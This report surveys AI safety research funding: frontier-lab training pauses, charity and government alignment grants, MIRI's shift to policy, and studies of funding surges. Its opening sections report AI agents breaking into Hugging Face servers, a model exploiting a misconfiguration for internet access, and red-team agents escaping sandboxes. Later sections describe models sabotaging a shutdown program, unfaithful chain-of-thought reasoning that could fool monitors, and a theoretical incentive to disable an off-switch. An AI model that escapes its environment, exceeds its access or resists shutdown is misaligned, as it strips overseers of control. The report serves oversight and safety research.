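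OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice within three months. In July, a group of its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones, and said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

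In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again and resumed it on 1 October. During the pause it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program.

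The pauses are good evidence that safety concerns can stop valuable work even at a company with large losses, but they aren't evidence that the company does more foundational research. OpenAI used the time mainly to isolate its computers, test its defences and expand its monitoring, which were urgent needs for models it already had. A pause can even delay alignment research that uses the same models, although in August OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first.

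The new monitoring uses detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. This 20% is separate from the 2023 pledge, because monitoring requires it whether or not anyone is studying how to align later systems.

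Monitoring still depends on unanswered research questions. It relies partly on reading a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text does not always reflect a model's real aims (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce that risk. Knowing when to trust a model's written reasoning would help current and later products, so the incidents may give companies a commercial reason to fund some foundational work.

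Anthropic did not join the August pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that never pauses could have better safeguards or a higher tolerance for risk, and neither would indicate how much long-horizon research it funds.

### What the companies don't disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish regular accounts that separate long-horizon safety research from product safety. To tell whether commercial growth has crowded out long-horizon research, outsiders would need each company's yearly spending, staff and computing power for both kinds of work, using consistent definitions. They would also need to know how often managers refused long-horizon safety teams' requests for chips, compared with requests from other teams.

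Publications are a poor measure of how much AI companies invest in long-horizon safety research, because a paper doesn't show how much work went into it. Headcounts are also unreliable, because a company can move researchers between teams or change what it calls safety. OpenAI made an unusually specific pledge in 2023, committing 20% of the compute it had secured to date to research on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. But it never published the total, so outsiders can't calculate how much compute it promised.

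## Alignment research paid for by charities and governments

Outside the companies, safety research depends mainly on charities, which publish more about their grants than companies do about their research budgets. Their spending has grown sharply. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. In 2026 one charity, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than $1 billion. But mathematical theory, which dominated the field's early years, is now a small part of it, and the institute best known for that theory has mostly turned to politics.

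### Money, people and papers

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Those sums cover technical research, security, and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports $409 million for 2025 because it combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

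The table gives the bulletin's estimates for the six largest funders and the total for all 13, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Some work on other catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Defences against biological and cyber attacks, and AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Mostly other donors' money, given on its advice |
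| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | For 2026, all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Much work on governance and international cooperation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Efforts to restrict AI as well as research |
| All 13 funders | about 570 | about 1,850 | Some money counted twice |

Alignment research receives only part of this money, and the published figures don't show how much. The 2026 column also includes plans. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

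The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. The number of non-technical staff, such as policy researchers, rose from 100 to 500. The estimate comes from a list of known organisations, including AI companies, so it misses many academics who work on safety alongside other subjects.

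The number of papers has grown much faster. A language model screened the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 for work on misaligned or very capable AI, excluding fairness, factual accuracy and general reliability. It identified 9 such safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

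Specialist safety funders don't account for most of that growth. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the others probably came from ordinary AI researchers whose interests had shifted. Some may come from old projects that researchers have started to call "safety", since a program that reads only titles and abstracts will count them once the label changes.

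### Agent foundations and experiments on language models

The largest topic in the early 2020s was adversarial robustness, which means making a system resist inputs designed to fool it. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and accounts for 28% of the safety papers from all years. Agent foundations accounts for 27 of 2,328 papers, or about 1%.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. Its researchers ask what it means for a machine to have a goal, how a machine should reason about a world that includes itself, and whether its goals would survive if it rewrote its own program. They usually study idealised machines, so they don't need access to real ones.

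In *Corrigibility* (2015), for example, Nate Soares and three colleagues looked for a machine that would let people switch it off. Suppose a machine tries to get the highest score it can. It scores W for doing its work, or S for shutting down after someone presses a button. If it expects 10 from working and 4 from shutting down, it can gain up to 6 by disabling the button. One possible repair adds a bonus, θ, to the shutdown score:

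θ = E(W | no press) − E(S | press)

Here E means the expected value. The bonus is 6, so the machine expects 10 either way and has no reason to disable the button. But it also has no reason to maintain it, so if a wire comes loose and fixing it takes any effort, the machine will leave it loose. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals of this kind and concluded that the problem was still open.

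An experimenter would instead tell an existing language model that a shutdown was coming and watch what it did. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown program to finish a set of maths problems, in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. A test like this can expose a fault in a real system within weeks, but it can't establish that a model that passes would still pass if it were far more capable, which is the assurance theorists want.

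The move from theory to experiment is therefore mostly a change within foundational research. Much interpretability work uses real models but, like theory, aims at general understanding. The count of conference papers also understates work on agent foundations, because researchers in that field often publish on internet forums. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, has only nine papers in the same count despite generous funding.

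Older ideas can also survive under other names. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) traces the first technical directions to 2015–2017 and finds that newer directions more often absorbed the early ones than replaced them. Its yearly counts depend on which events its compilers collected, so they are better evidence of the order in which ideas appeared than of how much work each received.

### Why MIRI turned to politics

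The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, did more than any other organisation to establish agent foundations. MIRI had money, so its later change of course doesn't seem to be a case of theory losing its funding to fashionable experiments. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and $3.75 million the next year. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million, its largest donation up to then.

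By that time MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in their own results. In 2017 they had started new lines of research, which they kept mostly secret, and in December 2020 they told supporters that this work had largely failed.

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that the organization would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. He said alignment research had progressed too slowly, there and elsewhere, and was extremely unlikely to succeed before someone built an AI capable of causing human extinction. He saw more hope in an international agreement to stop such development. Since the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had also been more willing to listen than MIRI had expected.

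The agent foundations team left MIRI that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a worldwide halt.

The AI boom contributed to this decision by shortening the time MIRI thought it had and by giving it a larger audience. There is little sign that the boom contributed by drawing away MIRI's donors. MIRI's own research in the field shrank in absolute terms, but more from disappointment and urgency than from being crowded out.

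### The terms of the grants

Calls for proposals show more clearly what funders want. An early Open Philanthropy call led to $15.7 million in grants, all for projects that worked with deep learning systems. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set out plans to spend about $40 million on 21 topics, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. Projects would typically last six months to two years, though the charity could also support whole organisations.

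It marked eight of the 21 topics as favourites, most of them experiments on language models, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Only one topic was explicitly theoretical, on why trained models generalise well in some cases and badly in others. Applicants faced "a high bar" if they proposed conceptual work on future risks or entirely new ways to align superintelligence.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew. The charity was readier to pay for experiments than for theory, although it wrote that safety methods for superhuman AI seemed to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory".

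The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has been more open to theory but no more willing to wait for results. Its Alignment Project pools money from governments, charities and companies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications and had £27 million available, or about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects funded.

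UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for projects in general, but only 4 to 6 months for those the institute funds directly. One applicant asked whether it was worth budgeting for a postdoctoral researcher, given how long it takes to recruit one.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grant holders would normally be paid monthly in arrears after reporting on milestones. Proposals also had to be "actionable", with clear and tangible outputs. These terms would be awkward for a mathematician, who may spend a year discovering that a definition is wrong.

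UK AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, and its *Our priority research areas* covers both, roughly in order from most theoretical to most empirical. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one award, to Ben Van Roy of Stanford, for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. Economists at Yale and MIT won another, to study the incentives and information that shape an AI system's behaviour. AISI has not published the share of money that went to theory.

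The British government said in February 2026 that a second round would follow (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). According to a later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute still expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers whose ideas need five years of work can't rely on a programme that may run only once.

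The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, funded a more ambitious mathematical approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme aimed to have AI systems produce work together with a proof that it meets a safety specification, given a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a call offering £18 million to one team for the machine-learning part.

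ARIA cancelled that call in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, told ARIA (2025) that he would probably have rejected every applicant. He expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, so paying a team to develop those abilities had become much less valuable.

The agency kept and expanded work on the mathematical tools. The programme then moved towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, recalls that the original 2024 plan already sought to demonstrate economic value in safety-critical industries. In this case, commercial progress replaced publicly funded machine learning but left the more foundational work in place.

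### Larger sums for theory in 2026

The boom has also produced what is probably the largest grant ever for alignment theory. The recipient, Resolution, is a new non-profit that brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it and previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

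Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Hemmadi (2026) reports the September launch of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, with Tsimerman as scientific director.

Together the two grants equal about 17% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Theory's share could be lower than that, because Resolution will also run experiments, or higher, because the charity supports other theorists. But $170 million is 45 times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2017. This funder's spending on theory has almost certainly grown, though theory may have become a smaller part of the field.

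Little of that funding reaches people who work alone. Manifund reports that a fund for research on corrigibility, the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues studied, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 small safety grants a year, but it made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Other funders now offer small grants. BlueDot Impact had given $9.15 million by November, but more than half of that was for people changing careers.

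### Tractable problems and untested theories

Some theorists think these funding patterns reflect a deeper mistake. Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that most safety researchers chose problems they could expect to make progress on, whether or not the answers would prevent a disaster. Theorists often compare this to a man searching for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Resolution similarly argues that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical.

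Grant terms could easily shift funding away from foundational work, because an experiment on a language model will yield a paper within a year even if the result is disappointing, while an attempt to define a safe goal may yield nothing. Choosing the experiment is sometimes reasonable, since funding work on an important problem is a poor use of money if nobody can make progress on it.

Experimenters reply that theorists had too little to check their ideas against. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that researchers could not plan safety methods far in advance and would need to develop them through repeated trials on real systems. The machine in *Corrigibility* maximises a score that its designers wrote down, but nobody writes one for a language model's overall behaviour, so it is unclear how much the result applies to language models.

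Resolution concedes that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train the most advanced models, and it doesn't expect to prove that any neural network is safe. The hope is for asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems showing that, under certain assumptions about training, the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low once training time and data are large enough.

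One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a human judge. Researchers might prove that honesty is the best strategy when both sides play perfectly, but the proof would be useless if real training never led models to play that way. Resolution therefore wants to use learning theory and experiments to find out which strategies models learn in training.

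Early theory gave experimenters something to look for. Theorists had argued since the 2000s that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, long before anyone could test a language model for this. They were less successful at finding solutions. Their case would be stronger if a theorem led developers to train a model differently and the model then behaved more safely in tests it could have failed.

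### Whether slow research can finish in time

Coefficient Giving now thinks that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. If it does, research that needs ten years will be too late. MIRI concluded that people should try to gain time, while Resolution wants to use AI to speed up the research.

Suppose an alignment project needs ten more years of work at human speed, AI can do three-quarters of it ten times faster, and people must do the rest at their usual pace. The automated part takes 0.75 years and the human part 2.5 years, for a total of 3.25 years. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring the total below 2.5 years. If dangerous AI arrives in three years, the project finishes slightly too late. If it arrives in six, the project finishes in time, which it could not have done without AI's help.

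How much of the work people must do is therefore crucial. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs from autumn 2026 show that models can solve very hard problems once someone has stated them precisely, but few alignment problems have been stated precisely. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the best researchers' judgement about what is worth proving.

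Models can also make mistakes that are hard to notice, and a misaligned one might deliberately mislead people. Resolution's approach is to check automated work with both proofs and experiments, so that an error has to get past two different tests. It doesn't claim to know that this will work in time. In an interview that Reed (2026) summarises, Irving also discussed whether governments should slow AI development while researchers find out which methods they can trust.

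Uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive is a reason to fund some slow research. A funder who sees an even chance of it arriving within three years also sees an even chance of it taking longer, in which case a five-year project may finish in time. Coefficient Giving has one team planning for the next few years, while its other AI teams allow for a range of dates. It also wants to pay organisations early, because hiring takes time whatever their budgets.

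### Donors with technology fortunes

Much of the new money depends on the industry whose products the researchers study. Coefficient Giving relies mainly on Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Even the British government's Alignment Project received about a fifth of its £27 million from OpenAI. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said it wanted to support ideas researchers could pursue outside the leading companies.

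Donors might avoid funding research that could damage their investments. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in AI safety businesses, it gives its shares to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial interest in companies that its policy work might affect.

Falling share prices are a separate danger to this funding. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Manifund last updated its forecasts on 1 November, so they don't include any changes donors have made to their plans since then.

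How much a fall in AI share prices reduces a donor's giving depends on what the donor owns. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, keeps 60% of it in AI shares and gives away a tenth each year. If those shares fall by a quarter, its giving drops from $1 billion to $850 million, which is painful but still far more than most safety funders gave in 2025. If the foundation owned only AI shares, its giving would fall by a quarter. If the shares were in a private company, it might also struggle to sell them.

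Falling markets have affected this kind of giving before. In 2022, after technology shares dropped, Open Philanthropy reduced its planned donations to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and so did the FTX Future Fund, which had promised more than $100 million to causes including AI safety. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

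A bust would probably do the most harm to plans that rely on money donors don't yet have. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend or invest tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. Resolution hopes for money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's initial public offering. It depends entirely on Coefficient Giving until it finds other donors.

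Funding from donors who own AI shares has an advantage, because they have the most to give when AI is advancing fastest and the need is most urgent. It is less suited to long-term research. A bust would probably slow AI development and make researchers and computing power cheaper, so a ten-year project would have a better chance of finishing in time, but its donors would have less money to support it. Donors could protect the project by selling some shares now and setting aside several years of grants in cash, though they would then have less to give if the boom continued.

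## What studies across fields measure about funding surges

Following one field through a boom rarely shows what its researchers would have done without it. Economists and sociologists have come closer to showing this by comparing people whose funding changed with similar people whose funding did not, or by comparing hundreds of fields at once. Nobody has measured a whole hype cycle this way, but several studies measure parts of one, such as how much money it takes to get a scientist to change subjects.

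### The price of a change of direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how far scientists will move from their earlier work for more money, based on their responses to NIH calls for research on subjects the agency had chosen. Myers could estimate this because the calls differed in how much money they offered and in how close they were to each scientist's earlier work.

To measure distance, Myers used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine developed to find related papers. It scores two documents, a and b, by their shared topics:

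Sim(a, b) = Σ wⱼ(a) wⱼ(b)

Here wⱼ is the weight of topic j in a document. The weight is higher if the document mentions the topic often and few other documents mention it. Two abstracts about the Zika virus therefore score higher than two that mention cells.

*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) describes data on roughly 140,000 scientists and 20 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call. Scientists applied in about one pairing in 1,800. Whether they applied depended mostly on how similar the call was to their past work, and much less on the sum on offer. Being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

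Shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, a common unit of spread, took about four times the expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the amount as an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine in the same animals would be an unusually close next project, and a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV would be an average one. The scientist would need about four times the funding to be as willing to work on the monkey virus vaccine as on the dengue vaccine.

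Getting scientists to change subjects probably takes less money in a fashionable field. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps, which tend to be in subjects scientists have neglected. If scientists dislike a subject for reasons other than its distance from their work, the estimate counts that dislike as part of the difficulty of moving. A boom also offers prestige and the prospect of more grants, while a single call gives people little reason to retrain. Many winners of targeted grants went back to their main interests when the money ended, according to *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of the earlier version of Myers's paper.

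Even so, the estimate helps explain the relabelling in nanotechnology. If changing subject is this expensive, a scientist who wants a share of new money will usually do better to describe existing work differently.

### What researchers lose by moving

Scientists have good reason to want substantial funding before they change research direction. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined about 26 million papers and 1.7 million American patents and found that the further researchers and inventors move from their previous work, the less impact their new work tends to have.

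For papers, they compared the journals that a researcher's new paper cites with those the researcher's recent papers cited. If R lists the share of the new paper's references that go to each journal, and P does the same for the earlier papers, the size of the move is

Φ = 1 − (R · P) / (|R| |P|)

Φ is 0 if the two sets of references have the same mix of journals and 1 if they have no journal in common. Suppose a chemist used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally. Then R · P is 0.25 and |R| |P| is 0.5, so Φ is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

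Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7.4% of papers in which researchers moved least from their earlier work were hits, compared with 2.2% of those in which they moved furthest. The penalty for larger moves has grown over the past five decades and appears at every career stage.

Researchers who change subject may differ from those who stay, for instance because their old work was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that researchers had not chosen. Some researchers had built on a paper that was later retracted, which pushed them towards other subjects. The COVID-19 pandemic led many more to study the disease, in probably the fastest research surge ever. Papers on COVID-19 received far more citations than other papers, but COVID-19 papers by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work did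 worse than those by researchers who had moved less.

The pandemic also shows the limits of counting citations. A little-cited paper by a newcomer could still have helped a hospital in April 2020, and waiting for specialists to do all the work would have taken longer. When a surge isn't a response to an emergency, newcomers' lower citation counts are a stronger reason to expect disappointing results from them.

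### When private money replaces federal money

A boom in one programme can also take money from another. DARPA said it cut university computing grants after 2001 partly because companies were paying for more university research. Babina, He and colleagues asked in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023) whether private money is a good substitute.

The study's data covered every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, and everyone those grants paid. In 61 federal programmes, funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered, with no large change in the two years before the cut. Another 210 programmes never had such a cut. About 1,300 people had relied on one of the 61 programmes for more than half their funding, and 16,700 had relied on one of the 210.

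The basic calculation is

effect = (after − before, people in cut programmes) − (after − before, everyone else)

If both groups would have followed the same trend without the cut, subtracting one group's change from the other's gives the effect of the cut. The table gives the main results.

| Outcome | Effect of a large federal cut |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that had some | +29% |
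| Publications | −15% |
| Basic publications | −26% |
| Applied publications | no clear change |
| Publications that patents later cited | +29% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | −80% |

Private money replaced only part of the lost federal funding, and the research that disappeared was mostly basic. Of the patents that went to companies, more than 40% went to a company that had funded the research. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or to start a firm, while company contracts often give the sponsor rights to the results. That difference would explain why patents rose while start-ups fell, whereas a shortage of money alone should have reduced both.

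Two findings by Babina and colleagues suggest that the funding cuts themselves did the damage, rather than the programmes' subjects having run out of promise. Patents and start-ups in the same areas did not drop across the whole economy, where most inventors don't depend on federal grants. The effects were also concentrated among people whose grants were at least two years old, who would have needed new money soonest.

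Interviews and case studies suggest that a one-off cut typically followed a decision to give another programme more money that year. The study by Babina and colleagues therefore comes closest to directly measuring crowding out between public programmes. They do not report whether the favoured programmes were fashionable, so the study does not quite measure hype.

The publication results come only from biomedical papers, and "basic" means that a paper used relatively few clinical terms, which is narrower than the OECD's definition. When the calculation allows for correlated outcomes among people in the same department or programme, the fall in basic publications remains statistically significant, but the fall in total publications does not. Twenty-seven large temporary increases in funding had roughly the opposite effects, with more publications and fewer patents, but these estimates are imprecise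 because there were so few cases.

### Large fields and familiar papers

A field that gains money may still get less from each additional paper. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They argue that when thousands of papers appear at once, readers cannot judge each on its merits and fall back on work they already know. New ideas also compete with each other for attention, so fewer of them spread across the field.

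The ranking of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. When a field published 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation was 0.74. The top 1% of papers in electrical engineering collected 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

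Chu and Evans also used a measure of how far a paper displaces the work it builds on:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If these counts are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. A paper with a positive D counts as disruptive, because more later papers cite it without its references than with them.

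The shares in the table below are theirs, and multiplying them by the number of papers gives the counts.

| Papers in the field that year | Disruptive papers | Highly disruptive papers (top 5% of all fields) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 | 8.8%, or 88 |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 | 3.6%, or 360 |
| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 | 0.6%, or 600 |

As a field grows, it produces more disruptive papers, but they make up a much smaller share of the total. A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. On these figures, growth brings sharply diminishing returns in new ideas.

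It is also unclear whether field size is the cause. A young field may try many approaches until one works well, and that success may then both attract researchers and give them a settled set of papers to cite. Chu and Evans call the passage of time a salient alternative that they cannot rule out, though they found that size had an effect beyond that of time. Longer reference lists could also lower D, because they make later authors more likely to cite a paper together with its sources. Stable citations don't necessarily mean that a field has stagnated. Molecular biology has changed enormously since 1982, but its most-cited paper has stayed the same.

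In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported a related pattern in other sciences that use AI, whereas the studies of narrowing described earlier concerned AI research itself. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI tools. Scientists who used the tools published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI-assisted papers covered about a 5% smaller range of topics, and later papers that cited the same AI-assisted work were 22% less likely to engage with one another.

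Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so the career figures are probably too high as estimates of what AI did for them. The tools more plausibly caused the narrowing, because they work best where data are plentiful, but the effect is small. A narrower range among AI-assisted papers narrows science as a whole only if those papers replace others, and most of them may be additional work.

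### Promotional words in grant applications

The language of grant applications has changed much more visibly than their subjects. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Successful National Institutes of Health Grant Applications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) searched about 900,000 abstracts from 1985 to 2020 for 139 promotional adjectives and found that 130, including "novel", "scalable" and "actionable", had become more common.

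Some of the percentage increases are enormous because the words were so rare to begin with. A word that goes from one use per million words to 100 has increased by 9,900%, but a reader would still rarely see it. The abstracts come only from successful applications, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether the adjectives helped.

*Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared funded and unfunded applications. Applications with more promotional words were up to twice as likely to win funding, but they also tended to propose more innovative research, so reviewers may have responded to the words, the ideas, or both.

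The new adjectives may be another form of relabelling, so none of this shows that scientists changed their research. Hill and colleagues' measure would be a better test, because the literature a project depends on is harder to change than the adjectives that describe it. If applicants changed their wording but their papers kept citing the same journals, relabelling would be the likelier explanation.

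### Start-ups funded in hot markets

Some evidence suggests that funding surges lead investors to take more risks. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed more than 12,000 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those funded when investment was plentiful were more likely to go bankrupt and less likely to go public. But those that went public had higher valuations on their first day of trading, more patents and more citations to those patents.

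The pattern fits the explanation that plentiful money lets investors try riskier ideas, because someone else will probably fund the next stage if the first results are good. Carelessness alone would not explain why the successes were better than usual. The most experienced investors showed the same pattern.

Failure rates alone are misleading because they don't measure how much the successful companies are worth. Suppose 20 of 100 start-ups succeed in a quiet year and are worth $50 million each, for a total of $1 billion. In a boom year, only 15 of 100 succeed, but they are worth $70 million each, for a total of $1.05 billion.

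Promising technologies may both attract money and produce valuable companies, even if the money doesn't add to the companies' value. To account for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used changes in buyout fundraising. Buyout funds purchase established companies, but they draw on many of the same pension funds and endowments as venture capital, so when they raise more, start-ups tend to get more money too, whatever the state of technology. The results were similar, although a booming economy could still affect both funding and company value.

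This is the best evidence against treating a surge as pure waste. It applies less to foundational research, because venture investors expect to sell their shares within about ten years and need a company worth buying by then. A start-up can also be very novel without producing any general knowledge.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

Funders can also encourage risky research without waiting for a boom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appoints biologists for five years at a time and lets them change projects. The institute's first review is fairly lenient, and scientists it doesn't renew receive reduced funding for a while. A standard NIH grant pays for a particular project and usually lasts three to five years. A scientist who fails to renew it can lose the money at once.

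*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on grants like those from the NIH. Prizewinners are a better comparison than average biologists, who were unlikely to be appointed.

They were still not identical to the appointees, so the economists estimated each scientist's probability of appointment, p, from characteristics such as career stage and past publications. They then gave each prizewinner a weight of

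p / (1 − p)

A prizewinner with a 50% chance of appointment has a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance about 0.11, so the comparison group consists mostly of plausible appointees. Finally, the economists compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in ability.

The comparison suggests that the appointees published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also took up new subjects more often and published more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had written before. We would expect more hits and more flops from people taking larger risks. Prestige alone is a less likely explanation, because it should have made flops rarer.

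The weights adjust only for what the economists could observe. The institute's selectors read research plans and spoke to candidates, so they may have recognised people who were about to do their best work, which would look like an effect of the grant. Appointees also received generous funding and an honour that attracts good students. The study cannot separate the effects of these advantages from those of the grant's length or its tolerance of failure.

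It also concerns a small elite, and other scientists may respond differently. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered hypothetical grants of random size and length to a nationally representative sample of American academics. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. An untenured researcher with a seven-year grant may still need publications within three years to keep a job. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed, but overall they valued extra money much more than extra time.

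Answers about hypothetical grants are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, but the result is plausible, and it suggests that long grants should be paired with secure jobs. Funders could learn more by shortlisting good candidates and randomly assigning them long or short grants of the same annual value. Random assignment would prevent selectors from giving the long grants to the people they expect to succeed, and equal annual value would remove the difference in yearly funding.

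### A surge of $100 million a year

Myers's two figures imply a typical grant of about $330,000 a year, since quadrupling it adds $1 million. If a government put another $100 million a year into a fashionable field, it could fund 300 ordinary grants to people who already work in or near the field, or 75 grants large enough to move a scientist by one standard deviation. These numbers are only a rough guide because they use prices from the 2000s and apply to a small move. But an agency that wants many projects quickly will mostly fund people who are already close to the field.

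If the money is new, the surge would draw few established scientists from other fields at that price. Myers did not study students, and the surge could still attract many of them because they have less to lose by choosing a new subject.

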